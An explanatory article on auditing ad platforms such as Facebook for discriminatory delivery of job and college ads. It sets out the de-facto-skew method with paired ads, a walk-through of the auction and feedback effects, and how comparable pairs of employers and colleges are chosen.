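# Using known demographic disparities to test machine-learning systems for discrimination

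## How ad platforms choose who sees an ad, and why auditors compare two ads

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared two ads for delivery drivers that ran at the same time in February 2021 and were targeted at the same people in North Carolina. One was for the pizza chain Domino's, whose drivers were 98% male by the figure the paper used, and the other was for the grocery service Instacart, where more than half the drivers were women. Both jobs require roughly the same qualifications, so a platform that did not sort people by gender should have shown the two ads to about the same mix of men and women. Facebook's audience for the Domino's ad had a larger share of men than its audience for the Instacart ad, in line with the existing workforces, while LinkedIn's audiences showed no such difference.

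To test an ad platform's machine-learning system for discrimination, an auditor starts with a de-facto skew, a documented difference in who currently works at, studies at or uses two comparable institutions, whatever its cause. The auditor then advertises both institutions and looks for a delivery skew, a difference between the two ads in the share of recipients who belong to a given group. If the delivery skew runs in the same direction as the de-facto skew, the platform's learned predictions may be reproducing the existing disparity. This is a black-box audit, which uses only what an ordinary customer of the system can see and do, so anyone with an advertiser's account can try it. The ads for the 2021 study cost close to $5,000.

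### Targeting, delivery and the auction

The advertiser and the platform both help decide who sees an ad. In ad targeting, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see it. On Meta's Facebook and Instagram, an advertiser can upload a list of specific people, ask for people who resemble its existing customers, or specify little more than a location and an age range. In ad delivery, the platform chooses which of the targeted people actually see the ad. If an advertiser targets a million people but pays for five thousand views, the platform decides who gets those views.

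Meta now encourages advertisers to let its delivery system decide more of who sees an ad. Meta's *Audiences Overview* describes a "broad" approach in which the advertiser sets basic limits and relies on the system to find the best people. Meta's *Advantage+ audience* page describes a setting that lets the system search beyond the audience the advertiser picked, within fixed constraints such as location and minimum age. For ads about jobs, housing and credit, Meta also restricts the categories an advertiser may target, to guard against deliberate exclusion. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that such restrictions also push advertisers toward larger audiences, which gives the delivery system more influence over who sees the ad.

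Delivery works by auction. Each time a person is using the app and a space for an ad comes up, the platform compares the ads whose targeting includes that person and shows the one with the highest score. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula for the score:

**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality**

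The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants. The estimated action rate is a prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as visiting a website or installing an app. According to Instagram, the models that make this prediction may consider what the person does on and off Meta's services. A relevance model is a learned model that predicts how likely a person is to respond to an ad, and so influences who sees it. Ad quality is a score for the ad itself, which other learned models calculate from signals such as sensational wording or viewers hiding the ad.

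The platform often sets even the bid, the only one of the three terms that appears to be the advertiser's choice. Advertisers on Meta generally set a budget and let the platform bid for each person on their behalf, so, as Imana and colleagues note, Meta's machine learning controls all three terms and the advertiser sees none of the values. The advertiser does choose the campaign's goal (views, clicks, applications), and Meta's *Bidding overview* confirms that the system uses this goal to decide which people get the ad. Since 2023, Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) has also adjusted the bids for housing, employment and credit ads while they run, to bring the demographics of each ad's audience closer to those of the people eligible to see it.

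Suppose an employer targets a job ad at a man and a woman and bids $2 per click. The relevance model predicts a 2% chance that the man will click and a 1% chance that the woman will. Ignoring the quality term, the ad scores 4 cents in the man's auction and 2 cents in the woman's. If the best rival ad scores 3 cents in both, the man sees the job ad and the woman does not, solely because of the one-percentage-point gap in predicted click rates.

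Other platforms use similar factors. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists bids, campaign goals and a quality score, and LinkedIn has told advertisers that it calculates relevance scores from a campaign's predicted performance. The models have become much larger since the first audits. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes a single foundation model behind ad recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, trained on several thousand of the latest processors. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), the system has milliseconds to retrieve and rank thousands of ads. The published outline of the auction has changed much less. In 2019 Facebook already listed a bid, an estimated action rate and a quality score, though it then placed the prediction about the individual user under "quality and relevance".

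### What one ad's audience cannot show

If the relevance model instead predicts 2% for both the man and the woman, the ad is worth 4 cents in either auction. The best rival for the man still scores 3 cents, but the best rival for the woman scores 5, because shops are paying more to reach women. The man again sees the job ad and the woman does not, even though the model treated them identically. An auditor who looks only at the final audience cannot tell this case from the previous one. More men than women may also have been online while the ad ran, which would skew the audience toward men even if prices and predictions were the same for both.

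Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) describe a case of this difficulty in *Algorithmic Bias?*. In 2016 they worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to place one plain ad on Facebook in 191 countries. The ad read "Information about STEM careers" and was targeted at both men and women over 18. The website bid at most 20 cents per click, and raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries where too few people were seeing the ad. Men received about 2.53 million impressions (showings of the ad) and women about 1.98 million. The proportional gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men received 45% more impressions than women.

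Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at a rate of 0.167% against 0.131%, which is evidence against the idea that Facebook's model had learned that women ignore such ads. Women also made up 54% of Facebook's US users, so they were not scarce there. Lambrecht and Tucker found no consistent relation across countries between the gap and World Bank measures of women's schooling, employment and legal equality.

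The bids that Facebook recommended to advertisers were about 5 cents higher for women than for men, compared with an average recommendation of 45 cents, and the difference was largest for women between 25 and 44. With the same price cap for everyone, the STEM ad would have lost many of the more expensive auctions for women. The website paid almost the same for a man's click as for a woman's, about 12 cents, which is consistent with the ad winning women's auctions only when they were cheap. In an online retailer's records, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in the shopping cart, which may explain why other advertisers would pay more to reach women.

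This account seems plausible, but Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the algorithm and call their own evidence on rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". The click rates are also weaker evidence than they appear. If women cost more to reach, the ad wins a woman's auction mainly when the model predicts that she will click, so the women who saw it were probably more interested than women in general. The model could therefore have predicted fewer clicks from most women than from men, even though the few women who saw the ad clicked more often. When Lambrecht and Tucker repeated the campaign on Instagram in the United States, the ad made 9,595 impressions on men and only 1,560 on women. There the men clicked more often, and a woman's click cost nearly twice as much as a man's. Price and predicted relevance would both push the ad toward men in that case, and a single ad cannot show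 how much each contributed.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a US state agency whose Google Search ads for a small-business website were shown disproportionately to men in 2024, although the agency wanted an even split. They list predicted relevance, competition for particular users and differences in user engagement among the main causes of such imbalances. An agency that wants to reach more women can spend more on ads aimed at them without knowing which cause was at work, but an auditor who wants to hold the platform's model responsible needs to know.

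### Two ads in the same market

In 2013 Sweeney reported that Google searches for names given mostly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads hinting at an arrest record, but she wrote that "we don't yet know" whether the advertiser, Google or society was at fault. Ali and colleagues later measured the market's influence separately by running one ad on Facebook at daily budgets between $1 and $50, changing only the budget. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest.

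For their tests of content, they therefore used paired ads, which run at the same time, target the same audience, and have the same settings, so that outside influences affect both alike. In the earlier example, the rival ads were worth 3 cents for the man and 5 cents for the woman. A second job ad with the same $2 bid and the same 2% predictions will also reach the man and miss the woman. Each ad has an all-male audience, but the delivery skew between them is zero, which is correct because the model treated both people alike for both ads. If the model instead predicts 3% for the woman and the second ad, that ad is worth 6 cents in her auction, and she sees it. The rival ads' values are unchanged, so the difference between the two audiences comes from the platform's prediction.

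The auditor doesn't need to know how many women were online or what other advertisers were paying, because these factors affect both ads and mostly cancel out in the comparison. They don't cancel completely. If the model predicts that everyone, men and women equally, will prefer one ad, that ad can win expensive auctions that the other loses, and more women will see it for that reason alone. This is a good reason to make the two ads as alike as possible.

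Ali and colleagues wanted to know whether realistic job ads would reach different people, so they did not try to make the ads alike. They advertised eleven occupations, including lumberjack, janitor, taxi driver, nurse, lawyer and artificial intelligence developer. Each occupation had five versions of its ad, four with a photograph of a white or Black man or woman and one with no people. Every ad ran for 24 hours on the same budget, to an audience drawn from about 1.8 million North Carolina voter records, half for white voters and half for Black voters.

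The ads reached very different audiences. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers one that was 75% Black. The janitor ads reached an audience that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. If content had not affected delivery, the percentages would have been similar across jobs, though not necessarily close to 50%. The study covers only the ads written for it, and other lumber ads might reach different audiences. It is still strong evidence that Facebook's delivery system, at that time, sent job ads to different groups because of their content. In a review of the method, *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) credit Ali and colleagues with the first use of paired ads and call the design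 the only known way to isolate the role of the delivery algorithm.

### The gap that remained

Lumber work and supermarket checkout work require different skills and experience. A platform could therefore explain the 2019 results by saying that its system looked for people with suitable backgrounds, and that more of the people in this audience who were suited to lumber work were men. US employment law leaves some room for this defense because it allows employers to advertise on the basis of genuine job requirements. The occupation results cannot rule out this explanation, because lumberjack and cashier jobs differ in both the qualifications they require and the usual gender of the worker, and either difference could have affected who saw the ads.

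Imana and colleagues designed the de-facto-skew test in 2021 to separate audience differences caused by job qualifications from those with other causes. They still compared paired ads, but both ads were for the same occupation, at two employers with similar requirements and demographically different workforces. Two opportunities with similar requirements and terms but a different de-facto skew form an equivalent pair. For example, a person who can deliver pizzas can generally deliver groceries, so a system that matched people to jobs purely by qualification would show ads for Domino's and Instacart to similar audiences. If the audiences differ, one possible explanation is that the platform's models have learned who tends to respond to each employer.

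The new design also required auditors to predict the direction of a difference in advance. Ali and colleagues could make 55 comparisons among eleven occupations, so they used a stricter statistical threshold, but they counted a difference in either direction as a finding. Imana and colleagues had to predict that the Domino's ad would go to relatively more men, and the opposite result would have been evidence against their hypothesis. Auditors have since applied the same reasoning to college ads, using pairs of schools that offer similar opportunities but have very different student bodies.

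## How a past disparity could reach a model's predictions

When Imana and colleagues made their prediction about the Domino's ad in 2021, they assumed a path from Domino's workforce to Facebook's relevance model. They wrote that platforms may use historical data to decide who sees an ad, and that this data "may reflect the de facto skew". *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) explains the path more fully for colleges, but also as a hypothesis. The researchers could not look inside a model to check it in either study.

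The path has five steps:

1. The disparity exists among the people the platform observes.
2. It leaves traces in the platform's data, such as clicks, page follows, activity on other websites and past ad targeting.
3. The model links the institution with personal traits that correlate with gender or race.
4. The resulting scores change whose auctions the ad wins.
5. The effect is large enough to measure.

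An audit finds a reproduced disparity only if every step from the past disparity to the model's predictions occurs. LinkedIn's even audiences in 2021 could mean that its model gave gender no weight, or that LinkedIn had little data about people who deliver pizzas.

### From a workforce to the platform's data

The evidence for a disparity that the platform can observe varies from pair to pair. The figure that 98% of Domino's drivers are male comes from a gender pay gap report the company published in the United Kingdom, while the ads ran in North Carolina. American drivers may well be just as male, but the report doesn't establish it. For sales jobs, Imana and colleagues chose to advertise Reeds Jewelers and Leith Automotive based on national figures for their industries. Women fill 62% of sales jobs in jewelry stores and 17.9% in auto dealerships, but either employer could differ from its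 industry. The college figures are firmer, because the US Department of Education publishes the racial makeup of each school. Black students make up 79% of the student body at Strayer University and 7% at Colorado State University.

A disparity among employees or students can affect the model's predictions only if it shows up in the platform's records. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking system at Meta whose inputs include the user's demographics and past behavior, the ad's content and landing page, data about the advertiser, and the user's earlier interactions with the ad. The behavior histories in the paper's experiments ran from 500 to 5,000 actions per person. Pinterest uses similar inputs. *ML-DCN* (2026) lists available demographic features and counts of a user's interactions with an advertiser.

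Some traces come from outside the platform. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization in Washington, D.C., sued Meta over college ads. Its *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded clicks about students' ethnicity and gender. It also notes that users can list their employers and schools on their profiles, and it quotes Meta as telling users that "we also infer things about you based on others' activity."

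Past ad targeting can also affect the data a model uses, even for people who never clicked. *COFFEE* (Roychowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that, with its method, a history of the ads a person had seen improved the predictions of Meta's ad models 1.56 to 2 times as much as a history of the ordinary content that person had viewed. If for-profit colleges aimed their ads at Black users, as Imana and colleagues say they historically did, a record of who saw which ads would contain that pattern.

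The influence of old data can fade, however. *Memento* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's models can lose more than half of their predictive performance on patterns from six months earlier if they train on a 30-day window. If a college changed its marketing years ago, the old marketing might then have little influence on today's predictions, unless the college's current students and followers keep generating similar data. Chen and colleagues built a system, which Meta now uses on Facebook, that retrieves relevant parts of a person's history from a year or more back. This makes last year's disparity more likely to affect a prediction, but it is little evidence that disparities that ended a decade ago still do.

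### Why a male workforce need not mean male clicks

The weakest step is from the institution to the personal trait. A workforce that is 98% male gives the probability that a driver is a man. The relevance model instead uses the probability that a man who sees the ad will click on it, and the same probability for a woman. Men and women could click at the same rate even if store managers hired mostly men, or if most of the women who took the job soon left. A model trained only on clicks would then have no disparity to reproduce.

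In some real cases, response and representation favor different groups. Women who saw Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM ad clicked on it more often than men did, although men hold most STEM jobs. The Equal Rights Center's complaint describes a 2019 ProPublica report on an ad for a summer internship at the Muslim Public Affairs Council. Far more women than men apply for the internship, yet Facebook's audience for the ad was 73% male. We can't determine from a single unpaired ad why the audience was mostly male.

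Whether a mostly male workforce affects a model's predictions depends on what the model learns from. By itself, it would have little effect on a model trained to predict clicks. Suppose that most of the people who list Domino's as their employer, or follow a page for its drivers, are men. The model can use this information as an input, but if it doesn't help predict clicks, training should give it little weight.

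A past disparity could reach a model more directly if the model learns from response rates. If men who saw earlier Domino's job ads clicked more often than women did, the model should predict the same for the next ad. But most of Facebook's data about Domino's is probably about customers ordering pizza, and there is no obvious reason why the customers should be as male as the drivers. If the model applies what it learned from pizza ads to job ads, the resulting skew could be small, or even the opposite of the workforce's.

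In the college study, Imana and colleagues emphasize that a past disparity could reach a model's predictions through "similar" users. A Black user who has never looked at a for-profit college could get a higher score for its ad because other Black people have interacted with the school, or because similar schools have targeted them. Meta confirmed in August 2026 that its ad models use records of which users interacted with which items, a standard technique called collaborative filtering. Roughly speaking, when a person has no history with an advertiser, the model bases its prediction on people whose histories resemble hers. If those histories correlate with race or gender, the prediction reflects her group's average response, whatever her own interests are.

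This third possibility is important because it doesn't require the model to know anyone's race or gender. According to the complaint, Meta reported in January 2023 that it had modified delivery for housing, employment and credit ads so that the algorithms do not use self-reported protected characteristics. The algorithms could still separate men from women when delivering those ads by using behavior that correlates with gender. The complaint says Meta has not indicated that it will make the same change for college ads.

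### Images that software could read and people could not

There is better evidence that the platform predicts from the content of an ad before anyone has responded to it. In 2019, Ali and colleagues noticed that their ads had skewed audiences from the start. They ran one ad about bodybuilding and another about cosmetics, then swapped the two images after about six and a half hours. Within an hour, the gender mix of the two audiences had reversed, though men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly. This suggested that Facebook's software had classified the new images and redirected the ads accordingly.

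To test this idea, the researchers made images that software could read but people could not see. They took five images that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made a 98% transparent copy of each. The copies still held the pictures' data but looked like blank squares on Facebook's white background, which the researchers confirmed by sending some of the ads to themselves. They then ran 25 ads at once: ten with the visible images, ten with the near-invisible copies and five with truly blank images. All the ads had the same text, link and bidding strategy.

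Among users selected by random phone numbers, the ads with near-invisible "masculine" images reached an audience that was over 43% male, compared with 39% for the "feminine" ones. When the ads targeted all US users, the male shares were 58% and 44%. The ads with near-invisible images reached about the same gender mix as those with the visible originals, and the ads with blank images fell in between. People could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so the difference had to come from software that read the image files.

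Ali and colleagues did not know how that software worked, and a faint trace of each picture may have remained after Facebook placed it on a white background. That wouldn't weaken the conclusion, because users still couldn't see the trace. They had asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible rather than those likely to click, but the predictions still affected delivery.

The experiment strongly supports a link between an ad's content and the gender of its audience, but it tested pictures, whose effect may differ from that of an employer's identity. Another test from the same study is a closer analogy. Its ads had no text or picture, only a link to bodybuilding.com or elle.com. The audience was 48% male for the bodybuilding.com ads and 40% male for the elle.com ads, so the destination alone seems to have made some difference. However, users could see the website's name, so their responses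 may have contributed to the gap.

The 2021 job ads also depended on content. The researchers placed these ads themselves, so Facebook could not use the paying account to look up Nvidia's or Netflix's past advertising. The software and sales ads linked to job postings on LinkedIn rather than to the employers' own websites. The model had to recognize the employer from a name, logo, photograph or description, or learn from the first people who responded.

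### A toy model of delivery and feedback

In a hypothetical example, employers A and B advertise similar jobs to an audience that is half men and half women. The platform shows each ad to men and women in proportion to their predicted response rates.

| | Predicted response, men | Predicted response, women | Men in the ad's audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 2.0% | 1.0% | 67% |
| Employer B | 1.4% | 1.6% | 47% |

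For A, the share of men is 2.0 / (2.0 + 1.0), or 67%. For B, it is 1.4 / (1.4 + 1.6), or 47%, so the delivery skew is 20 percentage points. The average prediction is 1.5% for both employers, so the skew doesn't come from one ad being more attractive overall.

A real auction doesn't divide impressions in proportion to predictions. At the earlier example's bid of $2 per click, A's ad is worth 4 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman, while B's is worth 2.8 and 3.2 cents. Assume the two ads don't compete with each other. If the best rival ad is always worth 1 cent, both ads can win every auction and the delivery skew is zero. If the rival is worth 3 cents, A reaches only men and B reaches only women. The same predictions can produce no skew or the largest possible skew, depending on the competition, so the size of the skew is a poor measure of how differently the model scores men and women.

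The skew also has to exceed the noise. If the predictions for A were 1.6% for men and 1.5% for women, and the reverse for B, proportional delivery would make the audiences 52% and 48% male. In the college study, paired ads with neutral images differed by 2 to 7 percentage points. Each ad had roughly 1,900 recipients, and the researchers could not distinguish the smallest of these differences from chance. A test of that size could easily miss a weak association in the model.

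Now suppose the predictions for A are wrong, and men and women would both click on its ad 1.5% of the time. The platform shows the ad to 2,000 men and 1,000 women and gets about 30 clicks from the men and 15 from the women. A model that divides clicks by impressions gets 1.5% for both groups. It should lower its prediction for men and raise it for women, and A's audience should move toward an even split.

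The correction may be slow. The mistaken prediction implies 10 clicks from those 1,000 women and the true rate implies 15, but the count would vary by about four clicks through chance alone, so one small campaign provides little evidence about which rate is right. *Improving Ads Ranking Models with Auxiliary Supervision* (Bhale, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta refreshes at least one of its main models daily, but a one-day audit probably measures mostly what the models had learned before it began.

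The same clicks could also entrench the error. Of the 45 people who clicked, 30 were men, because twice as many men as women had seen the ad. A system that targeted people similar to those who clicked, without adjusting for this difference, would treat A's typical applicant as male and keep the audience at 67% men indefinitely. A model that predicts the chance of a click per impression avoids this mistake in principle.

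Even a model that calculates rates correctly can keep making a wrong prediction if it never shows the ad to the people whose click rate it underestimates. Suppose A bids $2 per click again and the best rival ad is worth 2.5 cents. At the true rate of 1.5%, A's ad would be worth 3 cents to everyone and would win both men's and women's auctions. At the predicted rates, it wins only the men's. Data from men soon brings their predicted rate down to 1.5%, and the ad still wins their auctions. No woman sees the ad, so the model gets no data to correct its prediction for women.

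An underestimate of women's interest in a job ad can persist because the platform shows the ad to fewer women and so collects less data that could correct it. An overestimate tends to be corrected because the platform shows the ad to more women and records their responses. The problem is more severe for predictions about what happens after a click. Bhale and colleagues describe a Meta model that predicts purchases, app installs and similar actions and trains only on ads that users clicked, so a woman who never saw the job ad contributes nothing to its estimate of whether women would apply. A platform could find such errors by sometimes showing ads to people with low predicted response. The model could also learn from women's responses to similar employers' ads, if it treats those employers as similar.

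About half of that model's training examples also lack a record of whether the user acted. If these records were missing more often for women, and a model treated missing records as failures, it would underestimate women's responses. But it would do this for both ads, A and B, so comparing them would remove most of the effect.

More data won't help if the predictions are accurate. Women might really respond to A's ad half as often as men do, for example because they have heard that A rarely hires women. Each new campaign would then confirm the predicted rates of 2.0% for men and 1.0% for women. According to the complaint, Meta warned in its January 2023 report that models could over- or under-predict a group's interest, but also that "people's own preferences and behavior may reflect circumstances shaped by these injustices". An outside auditor would see the same 67% male audience whether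 or not the predictions were accurate.

### What Meta has disclosed since 2025

Recent descriptions of Meta's models make some steps in this path more credible, but they don't settle whether the weakest step occurs. Meta (2025) described GEM, the foundation model behind its ad recommendations, as learning from people's activity on both ads and ordinary posts. GEM passes what it learns to hundreds of other models. Meta gives the example of using responses to video ads on Instagram to improve predictions on Facebook. The platform's models can therefore pick up traces of a disparity in more places, and an association formed in one place can spread to others.

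Xiong and colleagues also report that the predicted click and conversion rates affect auction prices. Their work makes it less surprising that Facebook could respond to an employer's name, because the system they describe uses numerical summaries of content from fine-tuned versions of Llama, Meta's large language model, along with models that analyze images and text. A language model trained on text about a company could associate it with men or women before anyone clicks on its ads. A disparity could plausibly affect predictions in this new way, though Xiong and colleagues did not test for it.

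The longer behavior histories could either reduce or increase the disparity. A woman who has repeatedly looked at delivery jobs may now get a high score for the Domino's ad because the model has enough data about her not to rely on what other women do. But the system also compresses each person's history into a list of 2,048 numbers that isn't specific to any ad, and the ranking model uses this list when it scores ads. The list could easily contain patterns that correlate with gender, even if Meta never supplied gender as an input.

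Meta's engineers report overall accuracy and extra conversions. Xiong and colleagues, for instance, report a 4.3% increase in conversions. These papers show what kinds of data affect a score, but not whether a woman gets a lower score than a similar man for a particular employer. Meta's public explanations for users don't show this either. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* explains how Facebook selects suggested posts, but states that the AI it describes does not power the ads in the feed.

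### A new employer with no history

Suppose a new pizza company with no drivers, followers or past ads posts its first job ad. The company has no past disparity for the model to reproduce, but the model still has to score the ad. It can compare the ad's words, picture and landing page with those of earlier ads, and Meta says that information about content is especially helpful for new ads and for advertisers with little history. If the model has learned to associate pizza delivery with men, the ad may get a mostly male audience because of other companies' histories.

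The de-facto-skew test doesn't apply directly to a new pizza delivery company, because it has no workforce from which to predict the direction of the skew. An auditor could still use the company to find out what the model has learned, by running its ad alongside ads for Domino's and Instacart with similar wording and images. If the new company and Domino's reached the same mix of people while Instacart reached more women, the model would probably be responding to pizza delivery in general. If only the Domino's ad skewed toward men, the model would more likely be responding to Domino's itself. It is also unclear whether the model responds to the company or the industry in the jewelry and car dealership ads, since the evidence of a disparity there came from whole industries.

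If the new company's ad reaches an audience that is 67% male, and men and women respond and get hired at equal rates, about 67% of its first drivers will be men. A year later, an auditor could document this as a de facto skew and pair the company with a more balanced competitor. If the auditor then found a matching skew in ad delivery, the model would appear to be reproducing the company's past disparity, even though the platform's own delivery had created it.

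## Choosing two opportunities that differ mainly in who has taken them up

A new pizza company gives an auditor nothing to predict from, so a test for a reproduced disparity has to start with institutions that already have a history. Imana and colleagues used the same basic procedure for job ads in 2021 and for college ads in 2024:

1. Find two institutions of the same kind whose published figures show a de-facto skew.
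2. Check that the opportunities they offer have similar requirements, so that they form an equivalent pair.
3. Predict which of the two ads will reach relatively more women, or relatively more Black users, if the platform reproduces the disparity.
4. Run the ads.

Predictions need to come before the results because a match is easy to find afterwards. Suppose an auditor ran ads for 20 pairs of employers on a platform that ignored gender, and looked up the workforces only after seeing the results. The audiences in each pair would differ slightly by chance, and in about ten pairs the difference would run in the same direction as the difference between the workforces. The auditor could then publish only those ten. Writing down a prediction for every pair beforehand and reporting every result prevents this.

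The first step is probably the hardest in practice. An auditor needs figures on who does a particular job at each employer, and both employers must have a real opening for it in the same area at the same time, because the ads link to actual vacancies. Imana and colleagues found it difficult to pick occupations that met these conditions and tested only three. They note that private datasets contain more of the information an auditor would need.

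### Who could take up either offer

To explain what "similar requirements" has to achieve, Imana and colleagues define three sets of people, each inside the one before:

- **A** is everyone the advertiser targets.
- **Q** is the part of A that the platform's algorithm considers qualified for the job.
- **O** is the part of Q that is online while the ads run.

If the platform ignores gender, women's share of an ad's audience should be about the same as their share of O. The auditor can't observe O, but if it is the same for both ads, the two audiences should have similar shares of women. The auditor therefore targets the same list of people with both ads (same A), picks jobs with similar requirements (same Q) and runs the ads at the same time (same O).

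If two jobs require different qualifications, an auditor can measure a skew in ad delivery even when the algorithm never uses gender. Suppose that 1,100 men and 900 women in A have a driver's license and are online during the test. Two ads for jobs that require only a license should both reach an audience that is about 45% female. Now suppose the second employer also wants experience with large trucks, which 300 of those men and 100 of those women have. A platform that matched people to jobs purely by qualification would show the second ad to an audience that was 25% female, and the auditor would measure a skew of 20 percentage points. Running the second ad a day later could also create a skew, if more women than men happened to be online that day.

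The comparison only requires that a person who qualifies for one job also qualifies for the other. Most of the people in A don't have to be qualified for either. For example, the ads for software engineers went to a list of ordinary North Carolina voters, few of whom could have applied.

The definition of Q is slightly awkward because it depends on whom the platform considers qualified. If Facebook's model wrongly rated men better qualified to deliver for Domino's, Q would differ between the Domino's and Instacart ads, however similar the jobs were. The auditor should still count the result as a delivery skew, since nothing in the jobs justifies it. It seems better to define Q as the people who actually meet the requirements, which an auditor can at least judge by reading the two job postings.

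### Three pairs of employers

Imana and colleagues chose one high-skilled occupation, software engineer, and two low-skilled ones, delivery driver and sales associate. They included sales because LinkedIn's audience-size estimates showed that many people on their target list had sales experience. For each occupation, they predicted that the ad for the employer in the second column would reach relatively more women.

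| Occupation | More women | Fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart: over 50% of drivers | Domino's: 2% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Netflix: 35% of technical staff | Nvidia: 19% of all staff, perhaps 14% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewelry stores nationally | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in auto dealerships nationally |

The quality of these figures varies a lot. The Domino's figure comes from a 2018 British pay gap report for Sheermans Limited, part of Domino's Pizza Group, which holds the franchise for the United Kingdom and Ireland.

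The gender disparity is also greater among Domino's drivers than among its staff as a whole. According to Domino's Pizza Group's *Annual Report & Accounts 2018* (2019), women made up 29% of all staff and 53% of the managers in its UK company-owned stores. Nearly all the drivers in those stores were men. If the American workforce has a similar pattern, and a relevance model learns about Domino's from everyone who lists it as an employer, the model would associate Domino's with men less strongly than the 98% figure suggests.

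The Instacart figure is American, but it relies on the company's own reporting. NPR's *Why suburban moms are delivering your groceries* reported in 2019 that, according to Instacart, more than half of the people who shop for the app were women. Instacart's *Understanding the Shopper Community* put the share at over 70% in 2022, and Instacart (2026) puts it at 61%, from a survey in July 2025. Differences in how the company ran its surveys could explain some of the variation.

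None of this weakens the prediction much, because the prediction concerns only the direction of the skew. It would be wrong only if at least half of the Domino's drivers in North Carolina were women, which is hard to believe. An auditor who wanted to relate the size of a delivery skew to the size of the workforce disparity would need more reliable figures than the Domino's source provides.

In the comparison for software engineers, Netflix's 35% covers technical jobs, while Nvidia's 19% covers the whole company, including departments such as marketing and human resources, where women are usually better represented. The 14% estimate for Nvidia's technical staff is more comparable, but it comes from a third-party website and dates from 2020. Netflix's figure is 16 points higher than Nvidia's official figure and 21 points higher than the estimate.

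The evidence for the sales pair is the weakest, because the two figures are industry averages that may not describe salespeople. Imana and colleagues present 62% and 17.9% as women's shares of sales jobs, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics table they cite classifies workers by industry, not occupation. The 17.9% for auto dealerships therefore seems to include mechanics, who are mostly men. Women's share of car sales jobs could be higher or lower. An auditor could strengthen this pair by asking both employers for their own figures on sales staff.

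### Whether employers still publish such figures

As of 2026, British employers with 250 or more staff still have to file a pay gap report every year. The government's register lists nine annual reports for Domino's Pizza UK & Ireland Limited, the latest for 2025–26. Women made up 35.4% of the company's highest-paid quarter of employees and 20.8% of its lowest-paid quarter.

These numbers can't replace the 98%, however, because the register's summary divides staff by pay without separating drivers from other employees, and the entry is for a different company from the one in the 2018 report. The group sold its London company-owned stores during 2024, according to Domino's Pizza Group's *Annual Report & Accounts 2024* (2025). Women were 25% of its remaining 2,058 staff that year, but the accounts don't break this down by job either. An auditor repeating the driver test today could update the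 Instacart half of the pair but would need another source for the Domino's half.

This is likely to be a common problem, because companies are more willing to publish the makeup of their whole workforce than of a single job, and the de-facto-skew test requires figures for a single job. It may be easier to start with employers that currently publish detailed figures and look for an equivalent pair among them than to keep the pairs from 2021.

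### Three pairs of colleges

For colleges, an auditor can start from the Department of Education's College Scorecard database. In its 2022 data, Black students were 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. Imana and colleagues used this difference to decide where to look. They then listed individual four-year colleges whose own enrollment was skewed in the same direction as their sector, and narrowed the list with these filters:

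- an admission rate of about 50% or more
- online, part-time degree programs
- at least 5,000 students
- an active page on Meta's platform and current ad campaigns there

The admission filter serves the same purpose for colleges as similar job requirements do for employers. If two colleges accept almost everyone, almost anyone who could study at one could study at the other, so Q is nearly the same for both. Online programs reduce the influence of distance, since a person in North Carolina can enroll in a Colorado university without moving. The filters for size and advertising make it more likely that Meta has enough data about a school to have learned anything about who responds to it.

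Nine public and three for-profit colleges passed. The researchers ranked the for-profit colleges by how far the percentage of Black students exceeded that of white students, and the public colleges by how far white students outnumbered Black students. They then paired the schools in the same positions on the two lists.

| For-profit and public college | Black students | White students | Black share of these two groups | Admission rate |
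|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% | 13% | 86% | 100% |
| Colorado State University | 7% | 64% | 10% | 98% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% | 26% | 53% | 100% |
| Fort Hays State University | 2% | 50% | 4% | 91% |
| Monroe College | 42% | 3% | 93% | 49% |
| Arizona State University | 7% | 58% | 11% | 73% |

The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, leaves out students of other races because the researchers targeted the ads only at Black and white voters. In overall enrollment, the share of Black students differs by 72 percentage points between Strayer and Colorado State, by far the largest gap, and by 35 points between Monroe and Arizona State. Among Black and white students alone, Monroe and Arizona State have the larger gap, at 82 points compared with 76 for Strayer and Colorado State. American InterContinental and Fort Hays have the smallest gap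 on both measures.

Pairing by rank makes the disparities large, but only the filters make the paired schools similar, and the filters are fairly loose. Monroe admits 49% of applicants, just under the stated cutoff, while Arizona State admits 73%. The admission rate is also an imperfect measure of who is qualified, because it describes only the people who applied. Colorado State may accept 98% partly because students with poor grades don't apply there, though they would apply to a college known for taking everyone.

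The enrollment figures were at most about two years old when the ads ran, between April 2023 and April 2024, but they are not reported entirely consistently. The researchers' conference slides list Colorado State as 3% Black, while their paper lists it as 7%. The prediction is the same with either number, but an auditor would benefit from keeping a dated copy of the data and checking current enrollment before reusing a pair.

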